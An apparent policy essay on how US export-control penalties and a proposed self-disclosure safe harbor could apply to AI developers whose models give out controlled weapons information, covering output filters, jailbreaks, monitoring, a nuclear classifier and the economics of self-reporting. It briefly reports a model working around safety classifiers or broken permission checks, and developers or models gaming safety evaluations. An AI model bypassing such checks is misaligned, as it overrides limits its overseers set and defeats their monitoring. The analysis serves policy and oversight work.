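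Neither extreme is very realistic. BIS says it often closes isolated, good-faith mistakes with no action or a warning letter, so a developer with one surprising answer might pay nothing. BIS also generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction if the case settles early, and it takes into account when repeated violations came from a single inadvertent error, such as misclassifying a product. If BIS treated a subscription as one transaction, the persistent subscriber's 10,000 answers could produce a single charge, and the base penalty for a disclosed egregious case would fall from $1.87 billion to $187,237. The guidelines don't specify whether the transaction is the subscription, the conversation or the answer.

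The $20 transaction value is also open to dispute. BIS normally takes the value from invoices and similar documents. If these don't establish it, BIS can look at the market value of the item or the economic benefit to the company. A user on a free plan has no invoice. If BIS valued a radar design given to that user at $100,000, the base penalty for one ordinary violation would be up to $50,000 with disclosure, far more than for a user who paid $20.

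The date of discovery may matter most. Suppose the model gives 9,000 subscribers one controlled answer each before the developer's testers notice, and another 1,000 while engineers work on a fix. If BIS treated the first group as ordinary and the second as egregious, because the developer now knew, the disclosed base would be up to $90,000 for the first group and about $187 million for the second. (BIS decides whether a case is egregious as a whole, so it might not split the answers this way.)

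A developer can't do the same calculation for answers that fall under the ITAR, because DDTC's rule has no equivalent formula.

### Why rules for shipments fit a model poorly

The disclosure policies, like the export rules that Just Security criticizes, are written for separate transfers between known parties. BIS asks for the names and addresses of everyone involved and the quantity, dollar value and classification of the items. A company that shipped 40 pumps to the wrong customer, for example, can provide these details.

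A developer usually can't identify every violation, because its model may give a controlled answer to a particular kind of question only one time in 200. It would have to estimate the number from a sample. Suppose it has logs of 2 million conversations on the relevant subject, asks experts to classify a random 1,000, and finds controlled answers in 5. The best estimate is 10,000 violations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3,000 to 23,000. The developer can identify only 5 of the recipients, and it may get no credit for the violations it hasn't found, because it hasn't disclosed them. At two hours per answer, even this sample would take one expert about a year, well beyond either agency's deadline.

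Stopping a violation is also harder for an AI developer than for an exporter of goods. When BIS sets a penalty, it considers whether the company immediately stopped the conduct. An exporter of pumps can hold the next shipment, but a developer that blocks the exact question it found will miss the same question asked in another language, split into three harmless-looking parts, or placed inside a new jailbreak. The developer can be sure of stopping the answers only by withdrawing the model. It also can't retrieve an answer that someone has already read, whereas an exporter can bring an unlawfully exported machine back to the United States.

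A no-action or warning letter closes the case unless BIS later learns more about the same or similar violations. This is likely to happen to an AI developer, because its model may well produce a similar answer eventually. The earlier warning letter then counts as part of the company's regulatory history.

### One disclosure for a class of outputs

Agencies could let a developer disclose a class of answers instead of listing each export. The developer would define the class by the model versions, the technical subject, the dates and the weakness that let the answers through. It would also estimate the number of answers, describe its sampling method and include a few examples. Every answer in the class would get the same penalty reduction, including those that nobody has found.

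BIS's current rules already do part of this. If a company's initial notice and full account both meet the requirements, violations that first appear in the full account count as disclosed on the date of the notice. The quarterly bundling rule is closer in form, but it covers only minor violations, and a model's answer about weapons would seldom qualify. BIS could probably do much of the rest by announcing in guidance that it will treat a shared weakness in a model as a single inadvertent error. DDTC would need to do something similar.

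The boundaries of a class are harder to settle. A class defined as "any controlled answer our models gave this year" would amount to an amnesty, but if each class covered one radar part, the developer might have to file hundreds of disclosures. A reasonable test is whether one change to the safeguards should stop all the answers in the class. Engineers won't always know this when the developer first files, so the agency could accept a subject and a model version in the first notice and let the developer narrow the class later.

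The agency would also have to decide how many violations a class contains. If it counted one, the base penalty for a disclosed egregious case covering all 10,000 answers would be at most $187,237, which is very little for a large developer. If it counted every answer, the base would be back at $1.87 billion. It could compromise by counting one violation for each month the weakness remained. Six months would produce a base of up to about $1.1 million, and the penalty would grow with the developer's delay instead of with the number of people who use its model.

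### A protected period for repairs

A company that discloses a violation may also need permission to keep handling the item involved. The EAR forbid anyone to store, use, sell or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS accepts that anyone who files a disclosure knows a violation may have occurred, and it lets them request permission for these activities. For an AI developer, the item is probably the technology in the model's answer, so even keeping the transcript to test a fix might require permission.

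This permission applies to items that the company has already exported. It doesn't authorize further controlled answers from a model that is still running, and it doesn't excuse the violations that the company disclosed.

A protected repair period would fill that gap. For perhaps 30 days after the notice, BIS and DDTC would agree not to penalize further answers in the disclosed class as long as the developer took interim measures. BIS can already require such measures when it extends a filing deadline. The measures should depend on the danger. If a model gives out controlled data on machine tools, the developer might add a filter and keep serving everyone. If it explains how to weaponize anthrax, the developer should block the whole subject the same day, and the protection should cover only answers that get past the block.

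The main objection is that the government would be tolerating exports it knows about. That is a good reason to keep the period short and let either agency end it early. But in the earlier example, nearly all of the developer's exposure comes from the 1,000 answers given during the repair, so a safe harbor that covered only the first 9,000 would leave most of it in place.

### Full waiver or partial reduction

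Whether BIS waives the penalty or reduces it matters mainly in egregious cases, where disclosure currently removes only half of a very large maximum penalty. It makes little difference to a careful developer whose model gave a single surprising answer, because the base penalty after disclosure is already only $10.

One sensible approach is to base the relief on what the developer knew. Penalties would be waived for answers given before the developer discovered the violation, and for answers given during the repair period if the developer followed the interim measures. If it made a serious attempt to follow them but missed one, the penalties would be reduced. Answers given after the repair period would carry the ordinary penalties.

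A full waiver of penalties for everything before a developer discovers a violation would also cover a developer that avoided discovering one. To address this, the agencies could require reasonable testing before release. They could also waive the penalty but still record the violation, as the aviation regulator does for pilots who report their mistakes.

BIS can also impose a suspended denial order in cases that aren't egregious and caused no serious national security harm. The order lets the company keep exporting while it meets conditions such as training and compliance work. This would suit a developer with weak safeguards better than a small fine would. In a criminal case, giving up the proceeds would cost a developer very little, since 10,000 subscriptions at $20 bring in $200,000.

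### The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a safe harbor for the outside auditors and researchers who test AI systems, not for developers. They worry that auditors will decline to test the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, since auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine. Like Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal, the safe harbor would cover legal claims and account suspensions. Developers could offer much of it by contract before any legislation passes.

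Testers would have to work under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive information. They would also have to avoid conduct that independently violates the law. A tester might have to show after a dispute that it had met these conditions, so the protection would not be blanket immunity.

The condition about independent violations limits the proposal's usefulness for weapons testing. An auditor who shares a controlled answer with a foreign colleague without a required authorization would apparently lose the protection. The auditor could disclose the violation to BIS, whose policy is open to anyone who may have broken the EAR. But that would also reveal the client's problem, and the client could lose its credit if BIS opened an inquiry before the client filed its own report. Auditors and developers would do better to agree in advance to file together.

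Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about protecting developers. They want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. They think the case for shielding developers is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practices couldn't plausibly have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

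The argument is about liability in general, but the same reasoning applies to export penalties. It would support a full waiver when a skilled user gets past good safeguards with a new jailbreak, and much less relief when a plain question is enough, as it was in the Law Reform Institute's test.

### When a developer should lose protection

BIS already treats concealment, recklessness and a pattern of violations as aggravating factors. Under a safe harbor, these factors could end the protection altogether, so the rules would need to define them more carefully.

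Concealment is the easiest to define. It would include deleting logs after finding a controlled answer, knowingly understating the number of answers, or describing an old weakness as newly discovered. An honest mistake in the estimate shouldn't count. If the developer in the sampling example estimated 10,000 answers and later learned there were 20,000, the true number would still be within the range it had reported.

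BIS judges recklessness by whether the company ignored warning signs or failed to take even minimal care. A developer would clearly be reckless if its testers got a weaponization method from a model and it then released the model with the same safeguards. A developer that ran no weapons tests on a highly capable model probably should lose protection too. But a developer that tested properly should keep protection if a new jailbreak later defeats its safeguards.

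Repeat violations are much harder to address. The Justice Department can consider similar past misconduct with no time limit, and the aviation program waives a penalty only for pilots with no violation in the previous five years. Either standard would be too strict for developers that release several models a year and test them all seriously, because they will probably find answers containing controlled information in more than one model. A better rule would end protection only if the same class of answers returned after the developer had certified a fix, and if ordinary testing would have caught them.

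To adopt this rule, BIS would have to change how it treats repeat violations. It is more likely to seek a larger fine or an export ban when a company has several unrelated violations, because these may indicate serious compliance problems. But a developer that discloses several unrelated classes of outputs in a year may only have looked harder than its competitors.

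## What a developer must fix to keep its protection

A developer can certify a fix only if the rules define what a fix must achieve. For the developer whose public model explained how to weaponize anthrax, blocking one question is too little, and withdrawing the model is more than most companies would volunteer to do. Most real mitigations fall between these two, making the model less likely to give controlled information to someone not authorized to have it.

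### Filters and refusals

An output classifier is a smaller AI system that reads conversations as they happen and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. It reduces the risk that a stranger gets a controlled answer from a public model, and the developer can retrain it without changing the model. It misses harmful requests that look like something else and blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a two-stage design for stopping cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything about cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic considers these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible" to jailbreak.

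Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline requests, so it gives some protection even where no classifier is running. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an older Claude model, reports that the model responded properly to 99.78 percent of prohibited requests and refused 0.23 percent of harmless ones. But such tests, like the filters, check for harm rather than controlled information.

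Refusals can also get worse from one model to the next. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Claude Opus 5. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. Business customers who connect to the model directly may not use those instructions, so a developer has to test a fix everywhere it offers the model.

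A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from the industry body for frontier AI companies, treats this as promising but unproven. It would help most with open-weight models, whose outputs the developer can't filter, but only if done before release. Even then, a model may still work out a controlled answer from harmless sources.

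### Checking users and restricting access

User verification reduces a purely legal risk. A US person in the United States may read the radar design, so a reliable nationality check would make many answers lawful without changing their content, though not answers containing Restricted Data. But Anthropic had no such check when the June 2026 order required it to cut off foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

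Safety checks may not establish whether a user needs an export license. Anthropic has a verification program that gives life science professionals models with looser biology safeguards. A verified biologist is less likely to want to build a weapon, but a Swiss biologist may still need a license to read the model's answer. A safe harbor should therefore require developers to check a user's nationality before loosening safeguards on controlled subjects.

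Restricted access limits who can use the most capable version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can use Mythos directly. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system usually sends it to an older or less capable model. This is better for the user than a refusal, but it works only if the weaker model can't give the answer. A fallback could substantially reduce the risk in advanced biology but still reveal the radar design.

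Monitoring, which means reviewing conversations afterward, comes too late to stop an answer, but it can find misuse that the filters missed, such as a question that a user split into innocent-looking parts over a week. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic paired its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreak attempts. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had stopped, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. The claim is encouraging, but it comes from Anthropic itself and can include only the attempts it noticed.

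Monitoring also limits how many times someone can try to get past a filter. Suppose the filter misses 5 percent of requests and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 14 times has slightly better than even odds of getting an answer. If the developer suspends accounts after two flags, the user has to keep opening new ones.

### Technology control plans for staff

These measures do little about deemed exports inside the developer, because the people who test and repair a model often need a version without safeguards. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of this kind, and outside evaluators also test models without harmlessness training. The developer's technology control plan, including its logs and personnel screening, would have to cover this version and bind outside evaluators as well as staff.

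The plan reduces the risk that a foreign employee or contractor will read something unlawfully. It does nothing for the public, and it won't stop an authorized engineer from pasting an answer into a company-wide chat.

The plan also has to cover AI systems that work on the company's behalf. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Still, a plan that restricts a folder of test transcripts to US persons should also restrict any AI agents that a foreign colleague could use to search it.

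### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt to use government secrets to build a filter began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic didn't publish the findings.

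According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, much of what the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew about what a dangerous conversation looked like was classified, and Anthropic had to protect the user data in the real conversations it held. After a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic built a classifier from that list.

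The test used invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

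Together, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, a much higher share than in real traffic. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Zero false alarms in 81 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6 percent for conversations about nuclear subjects. The rate should be much lower for unrelated requests, such as recipes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

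Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. An AI system then summarized several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. An unannounced test like this is more convincing than a planned one, but Anthropic doesn't report how many times the classifier caught them, or its detection or false-alarm rate in real use.

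Another problem is that the classifier assesses whether a conversation is concerning, while the legal question under the Atomic Energy Act is whether an answer contains Restricted Data. The classifier could therefore miss a weapon secret given to a student who asked innocently, or flag a conversation in which a would-be bomb maker received only textbook physics.

### What 95 percent means in 100 million conversations

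Suppose a model has 100 million conversations, and in 100 of them the user seeks controlled information. The developer's filter detects 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking controlled information (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Everything else (99,999,900) | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. Real cases are so rare that even a good filter, with a tiny error rate on everything else, produces far more false flags than correct ones. If an expert spent two hours on each flag, checking them all would take about 100 experts a year.

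A second filter makes this manageable. If it keeps 95 percent of the true cases it receives and 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 true cases remain among roughly 1,090 flags, which one expert could review in about a year. But the two filters together miss 10 true cases, compared with 5 for the first filter alone.

The 0.1 percent figure is also optimistic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, reports that Fable 5 sent about 5 percent of use to a weaker model, and urges Anthropic to reduce that to 1 percent and then 0.1 percent. At 5 percent, 100 million conversations would produce 5 million interruptions, nearly all of them for people with no bad intent.

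*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its own tests. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. A developer repairing a safeguard could sensibly follow the same order, blocking a subject broadly and narrowing the block later. This would fit within a protected repair period if the developer could keep the broad block in place until the better filter was ready.

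### Three possible legal standards

A fix can already affect how the government treats a developer. The Commerce Department lifted the June 2026 export controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A safe harbor would need a standard that developers could know in advance.

Under a standard of **no controlled output at all**, the developer in the example fails five times, and it would fail at least once even with a 99 percent filter. It can comply dependably only by blocking the subject entirely or withdrawing the model. A safe harbor that ends whenever the model makes a mistake is also almost no better for developers than strict liability, because it protects only those whose models make no mistakes, and they don't need protection. The standard has some appeal for a working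 weapon design, where one answer could be enough to cause a disaster, but even there it makes more sense to require a very broad block than a guarantee that the block never fails.

The rules could set a measured performance threshold that requires a filter to detect 95 percent of harmful requests with false alarms of no more than 0.1 percent. The developer would know before release whether it qualified. But the nuclear classifier, which detected 94.8 percent, would miss this threshold by 0.2 points. It was tested on about 219 harmful prompts, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 percent, and nobody could tell whether it had really failed. Measuring the rate to within one point would take about 1,800 harmful prompts, which somebody qualified would have to write and label.

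A percentage also doesn't limit the number of missed requests. If the model's use grows tenfold, the same filter misses 50 instead of 5 and still passes. And the developer can measure detection only on test prompts, because it doesn't know which requests the filter missed in real traffic.

Under a **reasonable care** standard, a developer would keep its protection if it did what a competent company would have done. Officials would consider whether it tested before release, acted quickly when it found a weakness, and watched for repeat attempts. A developer could miss five requests and still qualify. The drawback is uncertainty, since officials would judge its decisions after something had gone wrong, when the missed jailbreak would look obvious. BIS reduced a similar uncertainty for encryption software by listing the precautions a provider must take, and it could do the same for models.

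The best general rule is probably to require reasonable care and to treat meeting a set threshold as evidence of it. A developer that met the threshold would be presumed careful unless it had ignored a weakness it knew about. A developer that narrowly missed it could still show that its other safeguards compensated for the shortfall.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous information

Suppose the developer could raise detection from 95 to 99 percent, but only by letting false alarms rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. It would catch four more requests and wrongly flag about 900,000 more conversations. That may well be worth it for anthrax, but almost certainly isn't for machine tools. No single threshold can be right for both, which is a more practical argument for tiers than the general principle that worse things deserve stricter rules.

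Nuclear security already works this way. Its "graded approach", which the Frontier Model Forum describes, gives the most stringent protection to the most sensitive targets, such as weapons-usable material. An AI version might look like this:

| Information | What the developer would have to do | Effect of foreign availability |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponizing anthrax; nuclear weapon design | Block the subject broadly, with a high detection threshold and government retesting | None |
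| Military radar or missile components | Meet a moderate threshold, monitor accounts and repair known weaknesses | Could lower the threshold |
| Ordinary technology with some military use | Take listed precautions and respond to reports | Could remove most of the duty |

Officials would need more than the control lists to sort information into tiers, because its legal category doesn't always match its practical danger. The experts the Forum consulted on theft and sabotage thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. So officials should also ask how much an answer helps the person who receives it.

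Foreign availability means that people can get comparable information from models outside the United States. The Just Security article proposes that the government consider this when judging whether a US model's outputs threaten national security, since blocking an answer protects little if a Chinese model gives it to anyone who asks.

To establish this, someone would have to ask foreign models the same questions and compare the quality of the answers. Asking through a foreign company's website could itself be an export if the question contained controlled information, so testers should download open-weight models and run them on US computers. They would also need to repeat the comparison, perhaps every six months, because a foreign model may catch up soon after a test.

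The argument that information is already available elsewhere is weaker at the top tier, because a second source for a weaponization method still gives an attacker another chance to get it, perhaps with better explanations. The foreign availability procedure is also part of the EAR, so BIS couldn't use it to relax the rules on ITAR technical data or Restricted Data.

### Who checks the fix

A developer knows its own model best, but it also has an interest in passing its evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with access to non-public information, and they define four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and auditors at this level rely more on what the company tells them than they would at higher levels. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors deeper access and covers the whole company. Brundage and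 colleagues don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

An agency would therefore have to accept some risk of being fooled. It seems reasonable to require AAL-2 for the most dangerous information and AAL-1 for most of the rest. Brundage and colleagues would also standardize auditors' terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry, and make auditors disclose financial ties.

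Private auditors generally couldn't verify a nuclear fix, because they would need authorization to see what counts as a failure. NNSA could, but a company can lose its government tester for reasons unrelated to its filter. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology after President Trump told agencies to stop working with the company. The dispute was about military use of Claude, but it could have put Anthropic's legal protection at risk if that protection had depended on a yearly NNSA test. A safe harbor should therefore keep protection in force if the government stops testing.

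### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend combining periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks. To check the anthrax fix, the developer could run the old prompts and new variations on them every day. An auditor would return whenever the developer released a new model, loosened the filter or learned of a serious jailbreak, and otherwise at least once a year.

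The certificate would name the model and filter it covers, and it would lapse if either changed substantially. But developers would put off useful repairs if every small update ended the protection. A short grace period would avoid this, as long as the automated tests still passed.

### Passing the test without fixing the problem

When legal protection depends on meeting a threshold, a company has a reason to raise its score in the easiest way. If the test uses plain English questions, the company can train its filter on plain English questions and neglect other languages and jailbreaks. It can also block every conversation that mentions anthrax, which raises detection but stops a farmer from asking about a sick cow. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers work on what their managers measure.

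A related problem already affects tests of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5.1 did particularly well in a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. METR told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1's training could plausibly have been optimized for similar tasks. An outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell how much of it comes from general skill and how much from practice on that kind of problem.

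Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. For a safe harbor, the agencies could publish the threshold and the subjects but keep the questions secret, and auditors could write new questions for each round. Some tests should be unannounced and come from accounts that look like those of ordinary users. Nuclear questions would need a classified setting. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has authorized its first cloud system for secret and Restricted Data. That system is meant for other work, but a similar one could let officials test a model without showing the developer their questions.

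When the test questions are secret, an honest developer can't learn much from its score alone. If it fails, it should at least find out whether the problem was a language, a jailbreak or a gap in the subject matter. The auditors can then retire the questions that revealed the most.

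## When a developer gains by reporting

A safe harbor is voluntary, so its rules on testing, reporting and repair matter only if developers choose to use it. A developer that finds that its model has output controlled information will compare the consequences of reporting with those of staying quiet and possibly getting caught.

### The reporting condition

Let S be the penalty the developer would pay if the government discovered the violation by itself, and p the probability that it does. Let d be the discount for reporting, and m the added cost of making a report. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average cost, reports if

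(1 − d)S + m ≤ pS

The left side is the developer's certain cost if it reports, and the right side is its average cost if it stays silent. The added cost m includes lawyers, experts to classify the answers, business lost while the developer blocks a subject, and any private lawsuits the report makes more likely. Costs the developer would also bear if it were caught belong in S.

Suppose the penalty is $40 million, the probability of detection is 5 percent, and reporting adds $2 million in costs. Staying silent then costs $2 million on average. With the 50 percent discount that BIS's guidelines offer on the base penalty, reporting costs $22 million. With a full waiver, reporting costs $2 million, the same as staying silent.

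Solving the condition for the discount gives d ≥ 1 − p + m/S. In this example, the developer needs a 95 percent discount because the government would probably never have caught the violation, plus another 5 percent to cover the cost of reporting. If reporting cost $3 million, even a full discount would be too small.

| Terms | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
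| 50% discount | $22 million | $2 million | No |
| Full waiver | $2 million | $2 million | Indifferent |
| Full waiver, and reporting adds only $500,000 | $0.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 50% discount, and detection rises to 60% | $22 million | $24 million | Yes |
| 50% discount, and every penalty doubles | $42 million | $4 million | No |
| Full waiver, and every penalty doubles | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
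| 95% discount, and concealment triples the penalty | $4 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 50% discount, and reporting earns a $25 million benefit | −$3 million | $2 million | Yes |

Doubling the penalties in the table gives the developer more reason to stay silent. With a 50 percent discount, each extra dollar of penalty adds 50 cents to the cost of reporting but only 5 cents to the average cost of silence. Harsher penalties encourage reporting only if the discount is greater than 1 − p, which is 95 percent here.

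A larger penalty for concealment avoids this problem because it raises only the cost of silence. BIS already penalizes deliberate silence to some extent, so the gap between reporting and silence is somewhat smaller than the first row shows. But even if the penalty tripled, a 50 percent discount would still fall $16 million short of making reporting worthwhile.

All of these figures are assumptions, and p is the hardest to estimate. There is no known enforcement action over a model's answer, so a developer could reasonably put p well below 5 percent. At 1 percent, silence would cost $400,000 on average, and even a full waiver would not make reporting worthwhile unless reporting became very cheap. A developer that fears an export ban more than a fine might still pay extra for certainty.

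### What the theory of self-reporting adds

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the simpler case in which reporting costs the offender nothing. The government examines people with probability p and fines those it catches. An offender reports if the penalty for reporting is no more than p times the penalty for getting caught, and the best policy sets the reporting penalty equal to that amount. In the example, a developer that reports would pay $2 million, a 95 percent discount.

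An offender pays the same on average whether or not it reports, so the discount for reporting gives it no new reason to offend. The government saves money because it doesn't have to examine offenders who report. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a large fine.

Adding m changes this. If reporting costs the developer $2 million in legal and technical work, a full waiver leaves it paying the same $2 million it would have expected to pay by staying silent. In this example, then, a full waiver is no more lenient to the developer than Kaplow and Shavell's discounted fine. But it is worse for everyone else, because a fine goes to the Treasury, while legal work uses up people's time.

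Kaplow and Shavell also consider what it costs the government to process reports and collect payments. Under their formula, if the government examines only 5 percent of people, self-reporting saves money only when an examination costs more than 19 times as much as handling a report. That ratio seems unlikely for AI, because an official who receives a report still needs experts to classify the answers. Saving enforcement money is therefore a weak argument for an AI safe harbor.

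A better argument appears in one of their footnotes: early notice of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage. A public model that still gives instructions for weaponizing anthrax is much like a spill that is still spreading. The government might sensibly accept a smaller penalty than the formula suggests to learn about the problem a month sooner.

Their article gives several reasons why people stay silent when they could report. The discount may be too small, which they think is common in practice. Some offenders underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, or don't know they have broken the law, while others know that their violation would be unusually hard to detect. A chatbot's developer could easily fit more than one of these descriptions, but its ignorance is the biggest problem for the theory. The basic model assumes that people know what they have done, while a developer usually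 has to test its chatbot to find out.

### The incentive to look

Testing can raise a company's liability. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees may deter some crimes, but it also uncovers others for which the government can punish the company. She proposed basing the company's fine on how much monitoring it did. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) noted that lawmakers were already replacing strict liability with rules that reduce or remove a company's liability if it acts to deter wrongdoing.

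Harsh penalties don't necessarily solve the problem. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a whole firm, as happened to the accountants Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring within professional firms. AI companies are organized quite differently, but their managers could also become reluctant to commission a test if a bad result might lead to an export ban.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how Coors, the brewer, paid for an environmental review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The company disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about otherwise.

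Their model separates the decision to investigate from the decision to fix. Investigating raises the chance that the government catches the company, because it produces documents and makes people aware of the problem. A fine set at the right level for a company that has investigated is too low for one that hasn't, because that company is less likely to be caught. So companies investigate too little, even when the fine would persuade them to fix whatever they found.

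The same thing happens in the AI example. Suppose an untested model has a 50 percent chance of giving out controlled information, and a proper test costs $1 million. If the developer doesn't test the model, the government would catch a violation 2 percent of the time. If the developer tests it and keeps quiet about the result, the test's records and witnesses raise this to 5 percent.

- If the developer doesn't test, its average cost is $400,000.
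- If it tests and stays silent, its average cost is $2 million.
- If it tests and reports under a full waiver, its average cost is also $2 million.

The waiver makes the developer willing to tell what it has found, but it doesn't give it a reason to look. Even if reporting were free, testing would still cost $1 million, more than twice the cost of ignorance. To make the developer indifferent, the government would have to raise the penalty for an untested violation to $200 million, five times the original amount. (The example leaves out the other reasons to test, which are evidently substantial, since the leading developers already do it.)

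Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is to raise penalties for companies that didn't investigate. But they suggest using evidence the regulator can see, because it usually can't see how hard a company looked.

One suggestion is to set the fine according to how the government found the violation. In the article's numerical example, the government catches 30 percent of companies that investigated and 15 percent of those that didn't. It finds a revealing document in 70 percent of the first group's cases and 20 percent of the second's. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, the average fine, counting companies that aren't caught, equals the harm for both groups, so a company is no longer penalized for having investigated. (The article gives the first multiple as "one-third," but its probabilities require one and a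 third.)

This reverses the usual treatment of an incriminating memo, which prosecutors would use to show that the company knew. It could work for AI, since a proper weapons evaluation leaves a distinctive record of prompts, answers and expert grades. But a developer could run a superficial test just to create the paperwork, so officials would have to check whether the test was serious.

They also propose an extra fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had investigated, for example by adding a cheap filter to stop a weaponization method. A developer that never looked for the weakness would pay more than one that found a problem too expensive to fix. The extra fine penalizes developers for staying ignorant, which a simple waiver rewards.

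The last suggestion is to reduce fines for companies that disclose violations, since disclosure proves that they investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico are less enthusiastic about this than most. A company might confess to minor violations, or even invent moderate ones, to make the regulator less curious about serious ones. The regulator also has to stay ready to investigate companies that report nothing, so it saves less money than the basic theory implies.

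### What companies told the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a similar experiment since December 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, set out the terms as revised in 2000. The EPA waives the whole "gravity" part of a fine, the part meant as punishment, if the company:

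- found the violation through a systematic audit program;
- disclosed it within 21 days, before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it to;
- corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another;
- cooperated with the EPA throughout.

A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by some other means gets a 75 percent reduction in the penalty. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or may cause serious harm. The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by not complying. The policy is only guidance, so it gives a company no enforceable right to the reduction.

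By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. To find out what these disclosures were about, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded the EPA's records of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with thousands of cases the EPA had found by its usual methods.

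Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the violations self-reported under the policy, but only 17 percent of those the EPA found itself. The fines before any reduction also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. In one prominent case, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

The largest cases probably didn't distort the comparison much, though three of them supplied 1,493 of the violations. Even if every violation in those three cases was a reporting failure, reporting failures would still make up about 85 percent of the remaining violations.

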